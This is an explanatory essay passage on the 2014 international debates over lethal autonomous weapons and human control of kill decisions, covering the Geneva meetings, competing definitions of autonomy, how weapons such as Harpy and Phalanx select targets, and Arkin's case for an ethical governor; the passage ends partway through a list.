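# Autonomous weapons and human control over decisions to kill: the debates of 2014

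## The 2014 meetings and the terms they used

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used limited versions for decades, mainly to defend ships and bases by shooting down incoming missiles faster than a crew could react. But in the early 2010s, governments, lawyers and campaigners were worried about a future weapon that would choose its own course of action in complex surroundings, without human supervision, and attack people as well as objects. Specialists called it a fully autonomous weapon, while headline writers called it a killer robot.

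In May 2014 governments held their first multilateral meeting devoted to autonomous weapons, at the United Nations in Geneva. Participants there and at three other gatherings that year debated whether a human must always make the kill decision, meaning the decision to use lethal force against a particular person or object.

### How the subject reached the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, raised concerns in 2011, but the public argument began with two documents from November 2012. The first was *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It reported predictions that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, and it called for a treaty to prohibit them before they did. It argued mainly that such weapons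 could not comply with the laws of war, but also that they would lack compassion, make wars easier to start and leave nobody whom a court could fairly punish for an unlawful death.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, came out two days later. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no country had previously announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The directive came out too soon to have been a reply, and it reads as an internal rulebook. It requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and sorts weapons by the approval they need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, go through ordinary procurement. So do supervised autonomous weapons that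 defend a manned base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select humans as targets. The same applies to autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needs the consent of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding.

This sets a condition rather than a ban, though even officers have read it as a ban. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required a human to authorise the engagement, and says he was wrong. The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 text in 2023 with a revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

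The UN first took up the subject as a human rights issue. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, called for a moratorium on the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Stir Geneva Debate*. In the same month a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Report on Activities*, by the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham (2014), gives a detailed chronology of what followed. Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, and 20 states responded. Several of them, including Brazil, France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States, wanted the matter taken up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead.

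The CCW is a 1980 umbrella treaty whose separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons. In May 2014 it had five protocols and 117 states parties, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2014). Campaigners liked the precedent set by one protocol, which banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had fielded them. They also liked the treaty's membership. Human Rights Watch's *Should machines be permitted to take a human life?* (2014) points out that the parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council, Israel and South Korea, and therefore major developers of the technology.

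CCW parties act by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal. On 15 November 2013, without objection, they instructed their chair to convene a four-day informal meeting of experts on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and to report on it under his own responsibility. His summary of the discussion would not commit any state.

### Four meetings in 2014

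The ICRC held the first meeting, from 26 to 28 March, with government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts, including roboticists, lawyers and ethicists. The states included all five permanent members of the Security Council, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea, as well as countries with no obvious stake in building the weapons, such as Kenya and Colombia. The aim was to understand the issue and share views. The organisers applied the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to the people who made them.

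The ICRC's record of that meeting, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), does not claim that the participants reached a consensus, but it does define terms. For the purposes of the meeting, "autonomous weapon systems" meant weapons that can independently select and attack targets. The ICRC named four "critical functions" in which such weapons had to be autonomous: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. Some weapons already in service met this definition. The ICRC observed that they mostly defended fixed positions, fired at objects rather than people, and worked in simple, predictable surroundings. The more sophisticated weapons that others had in mind did not exist, and the experts knew of no standard method for testing them.

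The CCW experts met from 13 to 16 May under Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, a French ambassador. Before the meeting, he described the job in the United Nations' *States to Discuss Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at Geneva Meeting, 13-16 May* (2014) as a thorough examination of the technology, its military applications and the legal and ethical challenges.

Sources differ slightly on how many states attended. Wareham gives a figure of 87, citing the UN's support unit for the treaty, but a few pages later counts 86 governments, made up of 74 parties and signatories and 12 observers. The Arms Control Association also gives 87. UN Geneva's closing notice, *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014), mentions record attendance but gives no number. The figure of 87 is probably better because it comes from a UN office, though the difference doesn't affect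 the debate.

UN agencies, the ICRC and non-governmental organisations also attended, including 40 people from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Outside experts opened the sessions on technical, ethical, legal and military questions. In the technical session, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology debated Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, a fellow roboticist with whom he had disagreed for years. Arkin thinks well-designed machines could spare civilians, while Sharkey wants humans to keep control of weapons. None of the 17 presenters were women, which Human Rights Watch called the one glaring exception to the meeting's success.

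Accounts differ on what the delegates agreed on. Ray Acheson, in *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, an editorial for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, wrote that "meaningful human control" over targeting had emerged as the main common ground, though India and the United States were hesitant about the phrase. Acheson and Wareham both favoured a ban, and their reading is based on the states that chose to speak. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reported that the only consensus, both in May and in November, was that the weapons needed more study.

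The CCW's annual meeting, on 13 and 14 November, had to decide whether the talks on autonomous weapons would continue. The United States saw value in continuing, according to its *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2014). Russia doubted that continuing was wise, Boulanin and Grip report in *Humanitarian arms control*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have ended the process by objecting, but it let the decision through. The parties agreed to hold another informal meeting of up to five days in April 2015, though the campaign had asked for a formal group of governmental experts. Simon-Michel told the Arms Control Association that the process so far had collected experts' individual views and that states now had to move towards official national positions.

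A week later, on 21 and 22 November, the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL) held a conference where participants did not have to agree on a mandate. CERL's *The Conference* describes its purpose as bringing scholars, officials, officers and activists together to explore the moral and legal challenges. Participants came from the US State and Defense Departments, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and about twenty universities. A panel on whether to ban killer robots included Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, a retired major general and the ethicist Wendell Wallach.

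The other sessions were more philosophical than the discussions in Geneva. One was about mercy and intuition, and whether moral judgement involves something that no algorithm could capture. Another was about whether automating a series of actions makes each of them easier to justify, as some philosophers have argued about threats of nuclear retaliation. The organisers also asked whether a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do or because of how its operator means to use it, a question the diplomats had mostly avoided.

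### In, on and out of the loop

Much of this discussion used the engineers' term "loop" for the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. Human Rights Watch defined three terms based on it in 2012.

A weapon with a human *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. South Korea's army used Samsung's SGR-1, a sentry gun placed along the border with North Korea, in this mode. Its sensors detected movement and sent a signal to a command centre, where soldiers judged whether the person was a threat and decided whether to fire.

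A weapon with a human *on the loop* selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, works this way in automatic mode. It detects, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and the ship's crew can stop it.

With the human *out of the loop*, nobody intervenes after activation. Israel's Harpy, a small expendable aircraft with a warhead, flies over an area, picks up radar signals and dives onto the transmitter without an operator approving that particular target.

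The labels were not always applied consistently. In its 2014 article Human Rights Watch described the SGR-1 as "on-the-loop", although a gun that waits for a soldier's decision is in the loop by the organisation's own definitions. There was also disagreement about which of the three categories counted as "autonomous". The Department of Defense counts a supervised weapon such as Phalanx as autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further input. Human Rights Watch treated such automatic defences as precursors to "fully autonomous" weapons, a term it reserved for weapons with no human in the loop at all or with too little supervision to make a difference.

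The November dispute over whether lethal autonomous weapons already existed was partly about terms. The Arms Control Association reports that Cuba and the Palestinian delegation cited American and Israeli drones as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, and that the Palestinian delegate alleged that automatic guns around Gaza had killed farmers. Britain said the meeting was not about existing weapons, and Russia said there were no working models to discuss.

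### The legal rules

According to Boulanin and Grip, everyone at the May meeting accepted that autonomous weapons fall under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Participants disagreed about whether a machine could satisfy it. Five rules come up repeatedly, and the first three apply to every attack, whatever the weapon.

*Distinction* requires attackers to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so whether a person may be attacked can depend on what they are doing rather than how they look.

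*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The test is based on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, and the law has no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

The rule on *precautions* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

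Under the *Martens Clause*, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no specific rule applies. Lawyers dispute whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only guides the reading of other rules.

*Article 36* of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each state to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons.

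### Whether a human must decide, and what

The participants in 2014 often argued about two questions at once. The first was whether a human must make the decision to kill, or whether a machine that obeyed the law well enough could be left to make it. The second was which decision people meant when they said that a human must decide.

In the May session on technology, by Wareham's account, the US delegation objected that weapons do not make decisions, because humans set the criteria and the machine matches its sensor data against them. On that view, there is a human decision behind every strike, even a Harpy's, because somebody decided that enemy radars in that area were to be destroyed. Heyns told the Arms Control Association that he wanted human control over "each attack", which is a more demanding standard. Both positions keep a human in charge, but the US position places the human decision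 at the choice of what counts as a target, which is closer to strategy, while Heyns's places it at the tactical choice to strike a particular object at a particular moment.

CERL's organisers drew a similar distinction, writing that the mark of human reasoning is the capacity to set ends and goals, and that autonomous weapons therefore suggest removing the human operator from the battlefield. The inference is doubtful, because a weapon that picks one radar out of several is pursuing a goal an officer set before launch. But if the enemy has since moved the radar onto the roof of a hospital, the strike may now be unlawful even though the officer's choice of target was sound when made, and no human has checked the radar's new location.

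## What it means for a machine to select a target

With most weapons, a gunner or pilot picks the place and time of a strike, and the weapon itself selects nothing. In *Target profiles* (2019), the British non-profit Article 36 describes this as applying force to a "where and when". The operators of a Harpy or a Phalanx instead give it a description of a kind of object, a "what", and the place and time of the strike depend on when its sensors detect something that fits.

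### From sensor to release

Article 36 calls the description a *target profile*, the set of conditions under which the weapon will use force. A landmine has a very simple one. Designers want an anti-personnel mine to explode under enemy soldiers, but a typical profile is just "anything heavier than 10 kilograms", which includes children and farm animals. An anti-vehicle mine has a narrower profile, because far fewer things press down with more than 150 kilograms.

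Weapons with computers and better sensors go through more steps:

1. *Sensing.* A radar, camera, heat sensor, microphone or radio receiver measures the surroundings.
2. *Detection.* Software picks out a signal that stands out from the background.
3. *Classification.* The software compares the signal with the stored profile.
4. *Tracking.* It follows the object and predicts where it will be.
5. *Choice.* If several objects match, it ranks them by preset rules.
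6. *Release.* If the remaining conditions hold, for example that the object is inside the permitted area, the weapon fires or dives.

The order can vary. Phalanx has to track an object before it can classify it, because its profile consists of speed and course.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), target classification had worked on the same principle since engineers invented it in the 1970s. The software checks whether a signal matches a signature in its library. The usual criteria are shape and height for a tank, speed or radio emissions for a missile, and sound for a submarine. The weapon cannot learn new signatures once it is in use.

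Whether an object "matches" a target is a matter of degree. Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes an anti-ship missile approaching an unknown ship. The ship's radar and infrared signals vary with the angle of view, and weather or enemy countermeasures may degrade them. So the software scores how well the signals fit its database, and the missile attacks if the score is above some threshold. The threshold can be high, but it can't require certainty, or the missile would never attack anything. Lowering it makes the weapon find more of the real targets but also attack more of the wrong objects.

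How much a seeker's errors matter depends on what else is in the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seeker recognises 90 per cent of tanks and misclassifies 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks. In a desert with 10 tanks and no civilian vehicles, it identifies nine tanks and nothing else. On a busy road with 10 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, the same error rates produce nine correct identifications and ten false ones, so more than half of the vehicles it classifies as tanks are civilian. Article 36 makes a similar point about a weapon that homes on engine heat, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

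### A worked example: Harpy

*HARPY NG* (2025), a sales brochure from Israel Aerospace Industries, says the weapon "searches, identifies, acquires, attacks and destroys enemy radar targets". In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, Watts and Bode (2023) survey 24 loitering munitions, which are expendable aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to attack. They list the original Harpy's range as 200 kilometres and its endurance as nine hours.

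Before launching Harpy, people set the type of target by specifying the radio frequencies its seeker will look for. They also choose when to launch it and where it will circle, and its fuel limits how long it can search. They can program the newer Harpy NG to attack a secondary target or ditch in a chosen place if it fails to find the designated target.

After launch, the seeker scans for the specified frequencies, and Harpy attacks when it finds a match. No operator approves the target, so the software determines which radar Harpy will hit, where and when, and whether it will hit one at all. The operators may not know any of this beforehand. IAI advertises that operators can launch Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. The strike could also come many hours after they last observed the area.

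Radar is one of the easier things for a machine to recognise because it emits a signal, but the signal only identifies a transmitter. Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, point out that the user has to assume the transmitter belongs to an anti-aircraft installation, since detecting it does not establish that it is a legitimate target. An enemy can also switch the radar off. Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which closely resembles Harpy, can reportedly break off its attack when this happens and resume circling.

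A later model, the Mini Harpy, has cameras as well as a radar seeker, and IAI offers it with both full autonomy and a "man in the loop". According to a report cited by Watts and Bode, the weapon can attack by itself when it homes on radar emissions, but a human guides it when it uses the cameras against something that does not transmit. The reason may be that camera images are harder to classify reliably, or that customers have legal worries. Watts and Bode caution that their information comes largely from manufacturers and the press, and that they don't know whether armed forces use the autonomous features.

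### How armies limited the weapons of 2014

In 2017, SIPRI counted 154 systems in which software did at least part of the targeting. In 50 of them, the software only assisted a human, who decided whether to fire. Another 49 could engage targets without direct human involvement. SIPRI could not establish whether a further 31 could fire alone. The remaining 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed.

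Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Phalanx shows how the limits the ICRC had noted on task, target and setting work together. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether it is predicted to hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. It ignores anything outside a preset range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. If there are several threats, guns of this kind generally engage the most imminent one.

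Nothing in this profile identifies the object as a missile. An aircraft that met the same conditions would also qualify as a target, whoever was on board. The weapon is tolerable because few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship, and because air-defence operators generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and define zones in which it is safe to fire. The Centurion, a land-based version of Phalanx, can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the ship version can also fire at fast attack boats. SIPRI thinks this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

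Some armoured vehicles carry similar defences, which shoot down anti-tank missiles and rockets at very short range. Israel's army used one, called Trophy, in Gaza in 2014. SIPRI cites a calculation that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was launched from at least 400 metres away. That leaves no time for a human to approve the shot, although the crew can switch the system off.

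The limits did not prevent accidents. In 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft after the system mistook them for incoming rockets. The ICRC attributes the error partly to operators' excessive trust in the machine. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly detected that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a descending warplane.

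Autonomous weapons generally attacked objects rather than people, and sentry guns were the main exception. SIPRI found only three models, all from South Korea and Israel. They recognise people by heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian, although Samsung's gun could reportedly recognise raised arms as surrender. South Korea developed that gun for possible use in the demilitarised zone, but SIPRI says that, contrary to the usual account, it was not stationed there. The 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone, and the army tried the gun out abroad instead, notably in Afghanistan and Iraq.

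Sources disagree about how independent Samsung's gun was. The ICRC's background paper describes an automatic mode in which the gun selects and attacks targets by itself, while SIPRI reports that it could only alert an operator, who then took control. The history of the Super aEgis II, a gun made by the South Korean company DODAAM, is clearer. DODAAM designed it to detect a person, speak a warning and fire with no human involved. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the command to shoot. According to DODAAM, all its customers use that mode.

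### The disputed missiles

Missiles that search for their own targets caused controversy in 2014, while defensive guns caused little. *The New York Times* ran a front-page article about the missiles on 12 November, and campaigners handed out copies at the CCW's annual meeting that week. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Missile Systems and Human Control* lists the weapons in the article, including Harpy, Britain's Brimstone, Norway's Joint Strike Missile and an American prototype, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile.

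The Brimstone missile was already in use in Iraq. In one mode, an operator assigns it an area instead of a specific target and has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly forces might be there. The missile uses high-resolution radar to search for armoured vehicles, and it can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. No one has to approve the target after launch. An operator can instead use a laser to guide the missile to a chosen target.

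Operators of the Norwegian anti-ship missile turn photographs of enemy vessels into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and the missile's infrared seeker compares its images with this library to determine a ship's class. Kongsberg, the manufacturer, puts the probability of accidentally attacking a civilian ship at close to zero. That could be right in open sea with a well-stocked library, but the estimate comes from the company that sells the missile.

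The American missile attracted the most criticism. According to Gubrud's account of the manufacturer's video, it can steer around unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out the one ship it will attack and plan its final approach, all without contact with a human. The Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, which exempted it from special approval under Directive 3000.09. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, agreed, arguing that it was simply a precision-guided weapon because a person selects the targets. Gubrud called it artificial intelligence operating outside human control.

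The campaign wanted to ban future weapons, and critics asked whether it now opposed existing ones too. It replied that its members could examine existing missiles to see how humans controlled them. Nobody had settled how much a person must specify about a target before the person, rather than the weapon, counts as having selected it.

### Four ways to draw the line

Paul Scharre of CNAS, a principal author of the 2012 directive, supported the US delegation's claim in May that weapons only match inputs to human criteria. He advised delegates not to anthropomorphise machines, which in his view do not make decisions. Gubrud disagrees, because a missile's computer has to resolve an uncertain case one way or the other, and he thinks engineers and ordinary speakers are right to call the result a decision.

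Much of this disagreement is about wording, since both sides describe the same process and neither thinks that the missile deliberates. But the US wording omits the software's role in identifying the particular ship to attack. An officer programs "enemy cruiser" into the missile without assessing the ship it later encounters. If the software misclassifies that ship, the missile hits a ship that no human chose to attack.

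The American position has moved closer to recognising this. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that weapons users can rely on to select and engage targets are "fundamentally different from other weapons" for that reason. It also cited a US military manual that allows for weapons making factual determinations, such as whether to fire, while people make the legal ones. The United States still rejects any definition based on how clever the machine is. It argues that the type of algorithm matters no more in law than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel.

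The directive's boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is hard to apply, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select "specific target groups" as well as individual targets. At the ICRC's meeting in March, a speaker using the directive's categories classed homing munitions that search an area for tanks as semi-autonomous, but loitering munitions that search an area for radars as autonomous. The two seem to differ mostly in how long and how widely they search. Gubrud asked how an operator may specify a "specific" group, whether by name, place, appearance or behaviour. He proposed dropping the distinction and calling any weapon autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human action. Scharre and his colleague Michael Horowitz objected that this definition would include a German torpedo from the Second World War that homed on propeller noise, and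 would make the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud answered that the fuss was about the future, and that a treaty could exempt older types.

Britain defined autonomy much more narrowly. An *automated* system follows preset rules with predictable results, while an autonomous one is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and chooses among courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. No weapon in service came close to meeting this definition. Britain could therefore promise never to allow the autonomous release of weapons and still use Brimstone, because its officials could count setting a weapon's parameters as human control.

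France took a similar position in May. It thought a formal definition was premature, as did the United States, according to SIPRI's yearbook chapter on the meeting. But Wareham records that France said autonomy implied an absence of human supervision, unpredictable actions and a capacity to adapt to a changing environment. It meant artificial intelligence that learns by itself, and it excluded existing automated and remotely controlled systems. This description identifies a real danger, because nobody can test a weapon in advance against rules it has not yet learned. But it is less useful for setting the scope of a treaty. Commanders want weapons that behave as expected, so a ban on unpredictable weapons might cover few that any army would want to buy.

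In 2011 the ICRC had drawn the same kind of line, reserving "autonomous" for systems that can learn or adapt and using "automated" for those that independently detect a particular type of object and then fire. By 2014 it had concluded that no clear line separated the two, since both select and attack targets within limits that people have programmed. It told the May meeting to look instead at these critical functions, and to study weapons that already performed them to learn what human control meant in practice.

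Applied to four cases, the definitions give quite different results:

| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Brimstone searching an area | Future weapon that adapts its own behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Autonomous, supervised | Autonomous | Probably semi-autonomous | Autonomous, if it selects targets |
| Britain | Automated | Automated | Automated | Autonomous, if it understands intent |
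| France | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Autonomous, if unsupervised and unpredictable |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous, if it selects targets |

Under the British and French definitions, autonomous weapons are almost entirely hypothetical. That suits a government that wants to keep its present arsenal out of any treaty, though it can also reflect a sincere belief that learning machines pose a new kind of problem. The ICRC's approach includes weapons that few people want to ban, so the debate has to be about which uses are acceptable. This approach is the better starting point for asking where humans make decisions, because a simple machine, such as a spring-operated anti-personnel mine, can select a target as surely as a sophisticated one.

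### Recognition in cluttered scenes

Experts in 2014 thought machines were poor at recognizing objects. The ICRC's background paper called the technology rudimentary and said it had difficulty distinguishing even a simple object, such as a tank, in simple surroundings, such as a field. One speaker at the March meeting said that developers could already build a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself if they accepted a high rate of failures and accidents.

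Sharkey and Brehm said that software could recognise a tank by its shape on a sandy plain but struggled to tell a tank from a truck among trees. Heat sensors would have difficulty telling a tank from a school bus. Sharkey and Brehm thought a future discovery might or might not solve these problems.

Three years later SIPRI's assessment was much the same. Recognition was reliable in good weather against an uncluttered background, but false detections rose significantly when either condition was missing. SIPRI relied on a 2011 review for this, so it is weak evidence that the technology did not improve between 2014 and 2017. SIPRI explained that recognition remained difficult because developers lacked images of targets, especially people, in enough different surroundings, and armed forces often classified the images that did exist. Machine learning could help, but developers worried about its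 unpredictability, and its use in target recognition was still experimental.

That last judgement has not held up. In *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), the campaign, by then called Stop Killer Robots, reported that weapons could operate for longer, over wider areas and against more types of target than before, and credited neural networks among other advances. A year later, Watts and Bode catalogued 24 loitering munitions, classing three as anti-radar weapons, eight as anti-armour and 13 as anti-personnel. The list shows how far the market had moved from targeting radars and incoming missiles, even before drones with onboard image recognition became common in Ukraine. It does not show that machines were selecting people, because many of these munitions depend on an operator to choose the target.

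General machine vision has improved even more. In 2017 SIPRI wrote that leading systems could recognise simple actions such as running but could not work out why a person was running. Today's general-purpose AI models can describe what people in a photograph are doing and suggest plausible reasons for it, so the example of the tank and the school bus is out of date.

It is harder to say how well fielded weapons perform. A munition has a small computer and a moving, often poor view, and the enemy is trying to deceive it. Success on ordinary photographs doesn't measure its error rate in battle, and secrecy about military test data makes outsiders rely heavily on manufacturers' claims. The pessimism in 2014 about machines' ability to recognise objects now looks excessive, but a figure like Kongsberg's "close to zero" still needs independent testing in the conditions where an army plans to use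 the weapon.

Better recognition also changes what the human specifies beforehand. An officer can understand a profile such as "moving towards the ship within this range of speeds" and can think of innocent objects that would fit it. Article 36 warns that when software has learned a profile from thousands of images, people may be unable to tell which features trigger a match, and the objects that trigger it by mistake may not look like the target to a person. An officer could then specify "tank" and get a weapon that identifies targets correctly far more often than older ones, but have less idea of what else it might attack.

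## The argument that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers

A weapon that recognises targets accurately can still attack unlawfully, because the law also requires attackers to hold their fire in many situations. Soldiers sometimes fire anyway. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who debated Noel Sharkey in Geneva, based the best-known argument for autonomous weapons on those failures. He thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war more reliably than people do, and that armies might then have a moral duty to use them.

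### Why a machine might behave better

Arkin's 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons why robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers. The most important is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who sees a stranger reach under a coat may die if he or she waits to find out why. A robot can wait, move closer or even let the stranger shoot first, and its commander can sacrifice it.

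Robots could also sense through walls, combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and act without fear or anger. A robot working alongside soldiers could record and report their conduct, which might deter crimes. Robots need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to read new information as confirming what they already expect. Arkin's example is the *Vincennes* crew's mistake about the Iranian airliner. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are a counterexample, because the machine made the error.

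Several of these are reasons to take the soldier off the battlefield, which an army can do without letting software choose targets. At the ICRC's meeting in March 2014, some participants argued that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could provide many of the same advantages. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no danger from the people on the screen and so can wait before firing. The improved sensors can send their images to a human, and a robot can record soldiers' behaviour without being armed.

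Arkin replies that remote operators commit abuses too, citing press reports from 2010 that blamed a drone crew for the deaths of Afghan civilians. He also worries that distance makes killing easier. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, is less worried about distance, and cites research showing that drone pilots suffer post-traumatic stress at rates similar to pilots in cockpits. This suggests that the killing is real to them, but it is little evidence of how carefully they choose targets. The case for autonomy over remote control therefore depends mostly on speed and on the mistakes people make even when they are safe, whereas Arkin's main evidence about human behaviour comes from people in danger.

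### The survey of soldiers in Iraq

Between 28 August and 3 October 2006, a team chartered by the US Army Surgeon General surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq about their mental health. The questionnaire was anonymous, and for the first time it included questions about battlefield ethics. Arkin reproduces these results, among others:

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
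| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or unnecessarily damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to obey the laws of war under such conditions, even with training.

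These figures do not describe the average soldier. Officials said they had chosen the units most exposed to combat, according to a news story reposted in Crooks and Liars' *lapses found in battlefield ethics* (2007). More importantly, the results mainly cover attitudes and lesser abuses, and give no rate of unlawful killing, the crime that matters most when comparing a soldier with a weapon.

In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official said that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who said they had mistreated people. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, argued more convincingly that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to ethical violations, and that troops might instead become distressed about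 things they had done.

Later research partly supports this but casts doubt on Arkin's pessimism about training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) examined a US brigade of about 3,500 soldiers in Iraq. Officers and sergeants led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes based on clips from films such as *Platoon*. The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. Heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, while post-traumatic stress was not a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for combat.

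The study had no untrained comparison group, so changes in the fighting may explain some of the improvement. Soldiers may also have learned which answers their officers wanted. But the training was cheap and seems to have helped, so Arkin's machine would have to do better than a well-trained soldier, not just the soldiers of 2006.

### Crimes that leaders order

Arkin lists many reasons why troops commit atrocities, including revenge for dead comrades, weak leadership, unclear orders, contempt for the enemy and pleasure in killing. He also lists reasons why people kill civilians, such as ethnic cleansing, forcing a population to comply, and killing people who might fight later. He writes that artificial intelligence does not think in these ways. That may be true, but the reasons for killing civilians are often those of political leaders and commanders, and a machine could carry out their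 orders without sharing their motives.

This problem came up in Geneva in a dispute about rape. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, had written for the ICRC's March meeting that "Robots do not rape", and he made the same point to the diplomats in May. He also thought it was easier to ensure that an engineer in a peaceful workplace follows the law than that a soldier in battle does. Heather Roff, a critic of autonomous weapons, replied that rape in war can be state policy, which a machine would not prevent. *What's Wrong with the Idea that 'Robots don't Rape'?*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, adds that a soldier can refuse an illegal order to rape, whereas a robot cannot. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that the flaws in the argument about rape also cast doubt on the broader claim that machines would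 follow the law better than soldiers.

Sassòli's statement is true of any missile. Machines would reduce rape only if armies sent them in place of troops who live among civilians, and the autonomous weapons under discussion in 2014 mostly did the work of gunners and pilots. Buying more loitering munitions would not prevent the kicking and property damage in the Army survey either, because soldiers would still be the ones searching houses.

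### How the ethical governor works

Arkin did want his machines to be able to refuse a strike. His laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with money from the US Army Research Office, designed a piece of software called the *ethical governor*, after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. A person must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility beforehand. The check then works as follows:

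1. *Proposal.* The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. *Evidence.* The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The identification also carries a certainty score, which has to reach a threshold set before the mission.
3. *Prohibitions.* The governor compares these statements with its list of forbidden attacks, drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
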